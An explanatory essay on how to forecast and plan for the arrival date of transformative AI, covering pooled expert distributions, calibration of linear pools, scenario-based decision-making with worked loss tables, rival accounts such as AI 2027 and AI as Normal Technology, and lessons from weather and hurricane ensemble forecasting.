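Ord anticipates two mistakes in responding to a broad forecast. A minister might pick the most convenient date because experts consider it credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others might wait for the uncertainty to shrink, but it probably won't until AI is transforming the world, when only crude responses are left.

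Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for that case. Governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may do too much of it and neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field. Those projects could matter a great deal if AI arrives in 2035, when the leading companies, the main technologies and the politics of AI may all have changed.

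Ord illustrates the trade-off with a book that takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By this measure alone, it is worth starting if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best immediate alternative. Ord adds that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to do some of it immediately.

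One commenter accepted the case for a broad distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. In their view, work on early arrival has more influence because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. They also expected this work to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work designed for late arrival tends to be less useful if AI arrives early. If that is right, someone unsure of the date should lean towards work on early arrival even if late arrival is more likely.

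Part of this disagreement is about the probabilities. The commenter gave full automation of AI research roughly a 50% chance within five years. That milestone differs from Ord's, but if the same figure applied to the book, the book would have to do twice as much good as the alternative. The commenter also conceded that longer timelines might offer more influence to people trying to improve the long-term future rather than prevent a disaster.

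Another commenter doubted that people working on AI risk are hedging well, arguing that too many work on making AI safe and too few on delaying it, even though safety research is less likely to finish in time if AI arrives early. A third pointed out that Ord's examples of transformation, such as AI that could take over or that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, might happen years apart. Ord agreed but replied that a more precise milestone would need a second forecast to connect it with the date by which people must be ready. Some of the width of Ord's curve may therefore come from how vaguely the event is defined, and more evidence about AI wouldn't reduce that part.

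### Do equally informed people deserve equal weight?

Ord's case for a wide forecast depends on treating other experts as epistemic peers, people about as well informed and as good at judging the question as oneself. Philosophers disagree about how much a peer's opinion should count.

Adam Elga defended the "equal weight view" in 2007. Suppose two friends with equally good records watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one friend favours her own judgment whenever they disagree, she will come to believe that she is the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga thought this absurd and concluded that, before looking into the particular disagreement, she should consider them equally likely to be right.

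Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports an 80% probability. One says 80%, and the other misreads it and says 20%. Under that view, both should move to 50%, even though the first person reasoned correctly. Kelly thought people should count a peer's opinion as additional evidence without discarding the evidence they started with.

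Kelly's objection matters most when someone can examine the arguments and find the mistake. If a forecast rests on an arithmetic error, humility is no reason to keep giving it equal weight. The objection is less useful for forecasting the date of AGI, because each side thinks it has read the evidence correctly and no one can yet check who is right.

Elga's view gives Ord only limited support. Elga noted that people who disagree about a contested moral question usually disagree about many related ones too, so each has reason to doubt that the other is a peer. The same can happen with AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 often also believes that current methods will keep scaling and that AI will soon speed up its own development, while someone who expects it in 2060 may reject both claims. Each will then think the other has made several mistakes. A person in that situation can still adopt a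 broad distribution, but their reason has to be that their own judgment about AI may be poor, not simply that peers disagree.

When forecasters defer to their peers, agreement between their forecasts also becomes less informative, as with the AI Futures Project's authors. The commenter who favoured short timelines therefore usually states probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to others. Deferring widens their distribution and moves its median later, though they think the difference is small.

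### How LEAP builds a pooled distribution

The LEAP panel applies the broad approach to hundreds of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The surveys are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each. Experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey.

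For many quantities, LEAP asks each person for the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, using a beta distribution if the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, like a percentage, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They then combine the curves in a linear pool, with weights that correct for differences between the respondents and the experts the survey was meant to represent. For example, people with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the aggregate results.

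The law of total variance splits the pool's variance into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. Across all the questions that allowed this split, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

For one question, respondents forecast what share of US working hours people would do with help from generative AI in 2030. They saw a starting estimate of 2%, and the median expert forecast was 18%.

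| Measure for 2030 | Share of working hours |
|---|---|
| Median of the experts' 25% answers | 9% |
| Median of their 50% answers | 18% |
| Median of their 75% answers | 28% |
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9–30% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% |

The middle half of the pooled distribution spans 27 points, while the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles are 19 points apart. The pool is wider because it also includes disagreement between experts. Its standard deviation is 22 points, with 53% of the variance coming from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 47% from disagreement. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points for a typical expert's forecast and about 15 points across the experts' central forecasts.

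For the end of 2025, the pool's standard deviation was only 5.7 points, and uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance. Disagreement therefore grew faster than uncertainty as experts looked further ahead. But on a question about sales of new drugs discovered with AI, disagreement's share of the variance fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. So experts don't always disagree relatively more about the distant future.

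The split also depends on the fitted curves. Half of each expert's probability lies below their 25% answer or above their 75% answer, and LEAP has no information about how that half is distributed within those ranges. Variance is very sensitive to these tails, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

The first three surveys asked about quantities such as investment and electricity use, not the date of AGI, so their split may not apply to AGI forecasts. The AGI dates the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2026 appear to be medians of the experts' separate answers, like the first three rows of the table. If so, the 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but leaves out most of the disagreement. If disagreement adds as much variance as uncertainty does, and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the middle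 half of the pooled distribution would be about 37 years wide.

### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the pooled distribution may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They cite a theorem from *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) about calibrated forecasters, for whom events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If all the forecasters are calibrated but their forecasts differ, any weighted average that gives each of them some weight is not calibrated. For yes-or-no questions, the average is too cautious, which extremizing tries to correct. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to whole distributions and showed that the linear pool of calibrated forecasts is always too wide.

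For example, suppose an AI's score on a benchmark will be 50, plus or minus two independent effects, one from computing power and one from training methods, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. One forecaster knows the first effect exactly, and the other knows the second. Each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is correct given what they know.

Averaging the two forecasters' central forecasts cancels part of their errors and reduces the typical error from 10 points to 7.1. But the linear pool's spread includes their disagreement as well as their individual uncertainty, so its standard deviation is typically about 12.2. The pool's centre is therefore more accurate than either forecaster's, although its distribution is wider.

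The same thing happens with any group of calibrated forecasters. Let W be the average of their own variances and D the variance of their central forecasts. Because they are calibrated, their average squared error is also W over many questions. The identity from the section on averaging then gives:

pool's variance = W + D

squared error of the pool's mean = W − D

The pool's variance is too large by 2D, so the problem gets worse as forecasters disagree more. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) describes the same tendency and proposes an "exterior-trimmed" pool, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts. For AGI, that would discard the forecasts with the earliest and latest dates, and so remove disagreement that Ord wants the curve to include.

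Gneiting and Ranjan prove the general result by looking at where the outcomes fall on each forecaster's cumulative curve. If AGI arrives in a year by which a forecaster had given it a 70% chance, the outcome falls at 0.7. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pool's curve is an average of the individual curves, so each outcome's position on it is the average of its positions on theirs. Averages vary less than the numbers being averaged, unless those numbers always move together. The pool's outcomes therefore cluster towards the middle of its range, which means the range is too wide.

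The theorem assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated, and LEAP's figures suggest that they are not. On the working-hours question, W is about 257 and D about 227. If the experts were calibrated and those figures were typical, the pool's mean would usually be within about 5 points of the truth, which would be remarkably accurate for a forecast more than five years ahead. Across all the questions, D is slightly larger than W. Under calibration, that would imply a negative squared error, which is impossible, so at least some of the experts' ranges are probably too narrow. This is not conclusive, because W only has to be at least as large as D on average over many questions, and both depend on the fitted tails.

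If experts are overconfident, the pool's extra width may be useful. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that linear pools often work well in practice because individual forecasts are frequently too narrow. The theorem alone isn't enough to tell whether LEAP's pool is too wide, too narrow or about right, because that depends on how far the experts' overconfidence offsets the width that pooling adds.

Forecasters who have enough past outcomes can correct the width directly. Ranjan and Gneiting's method passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, a cumulative probability of 25% becomes 16%, 50% stays the same and 75% becomes 84%. On the working-hours question, the range from 7.3% to 34.6% would then have a 69% chance of containing the outcome, up from 50%. Unequal values of α and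 β also move the centre, so they can correct a group that usually forecasts too low or too high.

*Forecast combinations* describes choosing α, β and the forecasters' weights together, using the values that would have made past outcomes most likely. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this method to forecasts of when an event will happen, the same kind of forecast people make about AGI. Weather forecasters can learn the correction from many past events. LEAP may eventually do the same for its short-term questions, but not for AGI. A correction learned from questions about electricity use or investment would help only if experts are equally overconfident about AGI.

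### What the width leaves out

Even a distribution of the right width can give the wrong probability to the years in the middle. The pool of forecasters A and B from earlier, who expected AGI around 2030 and 2050, has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 10.4 years. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2044, while the pool gives it about 2%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the late 2030s would need to know which shape was right.

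Knowing how much of the variance comes from disagreement also isn't enough to tell whether the pool has one peak or two. If a panel consists of two equal camps, each with the same bell curve around its own date, the pool has two peaks exactly when disagreement accounts for more than half of the variance. At LEAP's 51%, such a pool would have two peaks, but the dip between them would be too shallow to notice. If the experts' central dates themselves form a bell curve, the pool has one peak however large disagreement's share is.

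LEAP's method can also hide one person's divided opinion. A gamma distribution has at most one peak, and a beta distribution can pile up at both ends of its range but can't have two peaks inside it. Murphy and colleagues quote an expert who was torn between two stories, one in which AI is overhyped and runs short of training data, and another in which people refuse to accept that machines can be intelligent. If that expert expected either very little change or a great deal, the fitted curve could put substantial probability on a moderate outcome that the expert considered unlikely.

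## The case for keeping scenarios separate

The LEAP expert who was torn between two accounts of how AI will develop had to combine both into one set of percentiles. Some planners would rather write out each account separately and ask what to do in each case. They think forecasts that rest on different accounts shouldn't be merged, because the result may fit none of the accounts, and a plan based on it may fail whichever account is right.

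### A decision that the average date gets wrong

Suppose a government knows that a dangerous kind of AI will arrive either in 2030, with probability p, or in 2050. Preparing slowly is cheaper, so being ready by 2029 costs 4 billion, by 2039 costs 2 billion and by 2049 costs 1 billion. If AI arrives before the government is ready, the harm costs 10 billion. The government pays for its plan in full whatever happens.

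| Plan | Loss if AI arrives in 2030 | Loss if AI arrives in 2050 | Expected loss at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready by 2029 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ready by 2039 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Ready by 2049 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

At p = 0.5 the average arrival date is 2040, and a planner who relies on that date will get ready by 2039. This is the worst of the three plans, because it is too late if arrival is in 2030 and costs more than the 2049 plan, which would work just as well, if arrival is in 2050. The 2039 plan is never the best choice at any p, since its loss is always one more than the 2049 plan's.

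The early plan has a certain loss of 4 and the other plan has an expected loss of 1 + 10p, so the early plan is better if p is above 0.3. That threshold is the extra loss from hurrying, 3, divided by the loss that hurrying prevents, 10. If being unready caused a loss of 30 instead, the threshold would be 0.1. Two governments can therefore accept the same forecast and reasonably choose different plans, because being unready would harm one more than the other.

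If everyone agreed that AI would arrive in exactly 2040, the 2039 plan would be best, with a loss of 2, compared with 4 and 11 for the others. The average date is 2040 in both situations, but the best plan differs.

The linear pool largely avoids this problem because it keeps both dates. If one forecaster puts p at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.1, a planner who trusts them equally can average the two to get 0.5 and use that figure directly in the table.

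The best single date to take from a forecast depends on how the loss grows with the error. If it grows with the square of the error, the best date is the mean, because distant possibilities shift the best guess more than near ones. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best date is the median. Moving the guess a year later helps if AI arrives after it and hurts equally if AI arrives before it, so the best guess has half the probability on each side. If preparing a year too late does three times as much harm as preparing a year too early, the best date is the one with a 25% chance of AI arriving before it. For LEAP's median expert, that would be 2039 rather than 2050.

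A single date is not enough to choose between distinct plans. At p = 0.4, the mean is 2042 and the median is 2050. Planning for the mean leads to a loss of 6, and planning for the median leads to a loss of 5. The best plan is to be ready by 2029, which leads to a loss of 4. The planner needs to know the probability of each scenario, or at least whether p is above or below 0.3.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

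Often people can't agree on p. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. It exists when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are, or how good or bad they would be. Any one of these is enough, and disputes about AI often involve all three.

Conventional decision analysis gives each possible future a probability and averages the consequences. Lempert and colleagues accept this method for many short-term problems but think it fails over decades. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and interested parties tend to choose probabilities that support the policy they already want. In 1893, 74 commentators predicted American life in the 1990s for the Chicago world's fair, and nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe.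 One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, and another expected a three-hour working day.

Lempert and colleagues propose robust decision-making as an alternative. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy. Analysts suggest a promising strategy, and the computer searches for plausible futures in which it does badly. The analysts then revise the strategy and search again. They want a strategy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across many futures and by the values of the different parties, even if it isn't the best in any of those futures.

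Lempert and colleagues tested strategies for global sustainable development and found that no fixed strategy was robust. The more promising ones changed course as new information came in. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive.

Probabilities can come in at the end, when only a few uncertainties still matter, to test how much they would have to change to alter the decision. In the worked example, forecasters who put p at 0.4 and 0.9 disagree strongly, but they don't need to resolve this to decide, since both should prepare early. Two real forecasts, Ord's one in five chance within five years and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028, refer to different events, but probabilities that far apart could easily fall on opposite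 sides of a threshold like 0.3, and the disagreement would then affect the decision.

A planner can also choose a plan without using probabilities. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule that minimises the largest possible regret. A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for the future that occurs. In the worked example, the early plan's largest regret is 3, which occurs if AI arrives in 2050. The largest regrets of the 2039 and 2049 plans are 8 and 7, and both occur if AI arrives in 2030. A planner following this rule would therefore prepare early.

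The rule would lead to the same recommendation if p were one in a hundred, although the expected loss of the 2049 plan would then be 1.1 instead of 4. Savage knew that the rule could be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and that it gives a view the same weight whether one person holds it or a thousand do. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid these problems by looking for strategies that satisfy a wide range of expectations and describing when the chosen strategy would fail.

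### Triggers for changing course

In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to set dates to plan around. They want agencies to prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is.

The review describes several typical positions and the policy that each implies. "Scaling maximalists" think current methods are sufficient, expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s, and want urgent investment in safety. The most sceptical "paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning will hit fundamental limits. They expect AGI in the 2050s or later and would concentrate on governing narrow AI and avoid preparing too much. Averaging their dates gives roughly 2040, which falls in the range expected by another group in the review. That group expects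 AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s and recommends building capacity steadily. A planner who averaged the two extreme forecasts might therefore adopt a policy that neither extreme group supports.

Sarma and colleagues list measures worth taking on any timeline: building technical expertise in government, developing the ability to evaluate AI systems, finding ways to track progress and setting up forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only on certain timelines, and in the review their timing depends on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be taken before companies release an AI system, based on what it can do in tests, and should be planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Labour policy can wait for observed job losses, although governments need years to build up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance.

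The review also proposes that planners revise the assumptions behind their long-timeline scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and come close to the maximum score on benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

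The triggers are also hard to measure. Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so a system could pass the first trigger on one set of tasks and be far from it on another.

In the worked example, watching for signs of early arrival beats preparing early only if the warning is very reliable. Suppose the government adopts the 2049 plan, spends another 1 on watching, and can spend a further 3 on a crash programme if the signs appear in time. If the warning always comes in time and there are no false alarms, the government loses 5 if AI arrives in 2030 and 2 if it arrives in 2050. At p = 0.5 the average loss is 3.5, slightly less than the 4 for preparing early. But if AI arrives in 2030 without warning, the loss is 12. Even with no false alarms, watching is therefore better only if the chance of a timely warning before a 2030 arrival is more than six in seven. That is hard to achieve,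 especially if the most important progress happens inside AI companies and the public data come out later.

Planning for early arrival can also go too far. Sarma and colleagues point out that anyone can defend almost any precaution by mentioning a possible catastrophe. Premature regulation also does harm, such as favouring large companies over small ones and discouraging useful research, but this harm is harder to see because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Including it in the worked example would raise the cost of the 2029 plan. If that cost were 8 instead of 4, early preparation would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.7.

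The review also recommends that forecasters say how their dates depend on policy, a step the worked example leaves out. A 20% chance of an event is little help to a government that wants to know whether its own actions would change that chance. The AI Futures Project already states this dependence in part, since its 35–65% estimate assumes no deliberate slowdown.

### Two rival accounts of AI

Two well-known publications show how far apart such accounts can be. The scenario *AI 2027* tells, almost month by month, the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds the world's largest data centres and increasingly capable AI agents. In its notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, call superintelligence soon "strikingly plausible", although the authors' median date for AGI is somewhat later than the story's. *AI 2027* says that a rougher scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more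 than a year before ChatGPT, got many things wrong but correctly anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning and broad controls on chip exports.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects to spread through the economy over decades. Because the word "normal" caused some misunderstanding, they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they didn't mean to trivialise the task of adapting to AI. They wanted an alternative to what they call the "superintelligence worldview", in which AI is an exception to the way technologies usually develop.

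These accounts disagree about which policies do good, so a date halfway between them would not be a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to cope with many kinds of shock, and want governments to help AI spread. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. But if *AI 2027* is right, relying on resilience could mean losing the only chance to act. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan recognised how much depends on speed, contrasting ordinary policy with what would follow if the transformation took only a year or two.

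The two publications also summarise their forecasts differently. *AI 2027* depicts something like its authors' mode, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. A reader can't combine a mode with a median, or tell how much probability either side gives to the other's account. Narayanan and Kapoor did try to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, which may be more useful for deciding between the accounts than a date would be. (A later section covers how *AI 2027* has fared so far.)

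These two camps leave out some possibilities. Sarma and colleagues treat the growth of AI's abilities and its spread through the economy as separate questions, so progress could be very fast inside AI companies while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Outsiders would then know little about what the companies had built. *AI is not normal technology* accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact, a combination of views that doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

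### What experts expect in each scenario

It is possible to ask about scenarios and still collect numbers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

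- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

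The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so people may still be slow to adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Everyone then forecast economic outcomes twice, once overall and once assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for the middle of the century, including the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

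| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The overall forecasts hide the differences between scenarios. For 2025–29, economists expected growth of 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. That growth rate looks ordinary, although the economists thought significant AI progress more likely than not.

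Rapid progress would also make the outcome harder to predict. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecast gives about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Karger and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't plan only for the median outcome.

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecasts as LEAP had done, but into four parts. They compared the rapid scenario with the other two combined. The shares for economists were:

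| Source of variance | GDP growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty. Less comes from disagreement among them, which is mainly about the economic effects of a given level of AI, such as how quickly firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will replace old ones. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress contributes almost nothing. If these economists are right, planners who build economic scenarios around the arrival date of powerful AI would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth by finding out which scenario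 will happen. Scenarios about adoption would be more informative.

But the result depends on who answered. The economists thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth before 2030, so the probability they gave it hardly mattered. Suppose half had given the rapid scenario a 10% chance and the other half 90%. With an effect of one point, their disagreement about pace would add only about 7% to the variance. With an effect of five points, it would add nearly twice the existing variance. Cunningham's explanation could therefore still be right for a group that included people who expect explosive growth.

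Some details of the method may also hide disagreement about AI. The scenarios combine software with robotics, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may be imagining different machines. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also removed mathematically inconsistent forecasts, which made up between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question. A forecast could fail this check by giving the rapid scenario too high a probability to fit the overall forecast, so the check may have removed some of the people who most expected fast progress.

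### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

LEAP had used much the same scenarios in its first survey in 2025. It reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, leaving about half for the moderate one. Critics objected to the scenarios and to the way the panel asked about them.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that the survey's slow scenario was already very ambitious. In it, AI can write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and handle most customer complaints. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". The survey offered no option for AI progress stalling, and the label "slow" may have led respondents to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum.

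One of LEAP's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later progress has made the slow scenario's software requirements look much less ambitious. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of over three hours, while the scenario requires AI to do only about half of eight-hour jobs. The household robots may take longer. A commenter noted that Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Both sides may have been partly right, since the scenario combined abilities that are developing at different speeds. Even with the best-match instruction, readers of the results can't tell whether 28% expected a capable assistant or no progress at all.

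The other problem was that LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but wrongly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 36%.

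The right answer is 36% only because LEAP grades these answers by squared error, for which the mean is best. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20% because the expert thinks rapid progress is unlikely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the original answers are hard to interpret.

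The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel because it can grade those predictions in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario happened. It also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. As titotal suggests, a survey could ask for each expert's own probability as well as a prediction about the panel. Karger and colleagues' respondents were also judging what a panel of experts would decide, so their scenario probabilities may have a milder form of the same problem.

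### Convenient, vivid and missing scenarios

Scenarios without probabilities let readers choose the one they like. A minister who wants to avoid spending money can cite *AI as Normal Technology*, and one who wants emergency powers can cite *AI 2027*. In the worked example, the list of possible dates is useless to someone who can't say whether p is above 0.3. Lempert and colleagues would reply that people choose convenient probabilities too. They also think a set of scenarios can make it harder to choose the convenient answer, because it presents a comfortable future and an uncomfortable one together, as both possible. According to them, Shell responded more quickly to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a scenario. This is a good reason to discuss several scenarios together, but it doesn't help someone who reads only one.

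Vivid stories can also seem more probable than they are. Each detail makes a story easier to imagine, but it is also something else that could turn out differently. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to stories about slow, cumulative change. This could lead readers to favour a story about a sudden intelligence explosion over one about decades of gradual adoption. Authors can state how likely they think their story is, but readers may overlook this, as many news outlets did with *AI 2027*.

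Someone also has to decide which scenarios to include. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six models. Lempert and colleagues point out that none was deeply unpleasant, because the scenarios came from a United Nations consensus report. Their solution is to have a computer generate far more scenarios and to keep some that seem implausible, since wrongly excluding a future does more damage than wrongly including one. For AI, whoever writes the program would still be deciding which scenarios to include, because there is no accepted model of how AI develops.

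Adding a scenario can also change the decision. Suppose an analyst adds a third scenario to the worked example, in which AI arrives in 2028 and does three times as much harm to a government that isn't ready. A crash plan costing 8 would be ready in time. Under Savage's rule, the best choice is now the crash plan, because its largest regret is 7 and every other plan's is at least 23. This would be true even if the new scenario had a one in a million chance. If the analyst weights the scenarios by probability instead, the crash plan is better than the 2029 plan only if the chance of AI arriving in 2028 is above 4/30, or about 13%.

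## What weather forecasters have learned from blended forecasts

Weather services blend forecasts every day and learn within hours or days how accurate the blend was. The average of two possible storms may be a storm that none of the forecasts contains, a problem that also worries scenario planners. Few fields have tested blending so often, and weather services have published detailed accounts of when it went wrong.

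### Many runs of one model

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses physics to calculate how it will change. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often varying uncertain parts of the model as well. They call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. If the members are still close together after five simulated days, the weather five days ahead is fairly predictable, and the further apart they are, the less predictable it is.

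The ensemble mean is the average of the members. It scores well for a reason that is easiest to see in an ideal ensemble, where the real outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose the N members and the outcome are all independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The gap between one member and the outcome has variance s² + s², so a single member's expected squared error is 2s². The mean of the members varies much less, with a variance of s²/N, so its expected squared error is

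s² + s²/N = s²(1 + 1/N)

With 50 members this comes to 1.02s², about half the squared error of a single member, and the typical error is 29% smaller. Ten members are enough to reduce the squared error to 1.1s². Adding more members can't reduce it below s², the error from the part of the weather that nobody can predict from the available observations.

The formula holds for any shape of distribution, including one with two peaks. Suppose half the members of a large ensemble forecast no snow, half forecast 40 centimetres, and one of the two groups is right. The mean forecast is 20 centimetres. A member picked at random is right half the time and off by 40 centimetres otherwise, so its average squared error is 800. The mean is always off by 20 centimetres, so its squared error is 400, which is lower even though the mean is never right. As with forecast dates, the mean is a good choice only if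 being close has some value.

*Integrating Probabilistic Data into Operations for a Deterministic Forecast Process* gives two examples of the same problem in real forecasts at the US National Weather Service. In the first, one group of ensemble members puts the snow level, roughly the height above which snow falls instead of rain, at 4,000 feet, and another puts it at 8,000. The ensemble mean is 6,500 feet, so a site at 5,000 feet gets a forecast of rain, and the chance of snow disappears from the forecast.

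In the second example, near Dallas, most members show clear, cold, dry weather, but a group with a 30% probability shows warmer weather with widespread rain. The averaged temperature is below freezing. Software that combines this average with the 30% chance of rain produces a forecast of freezing rain, which no reasonable forecast had included.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position up to five days ahead and grades its forecasts after the season. Its forecasters consult both individual models and blends of several models. A simple consensus averages the models' tracks with equal weights. A corrected consensus gives more weight to models that have done well and tries to remove each model's bias.

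*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for the 2025 season. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), and the methods in each column all forecast the same cases.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day ahead | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
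| Official forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 | 53 | 112 |
| Google DeepMind ensemble mean | 26 | 67 | 173 | 45 | 87 |
| Corrected consensus | 31 | 87 | 162 | 57 | 121 |
| Simple consensus | 36 | 99 | 190 | 65 | 128 |
| European model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 71 | 136 |
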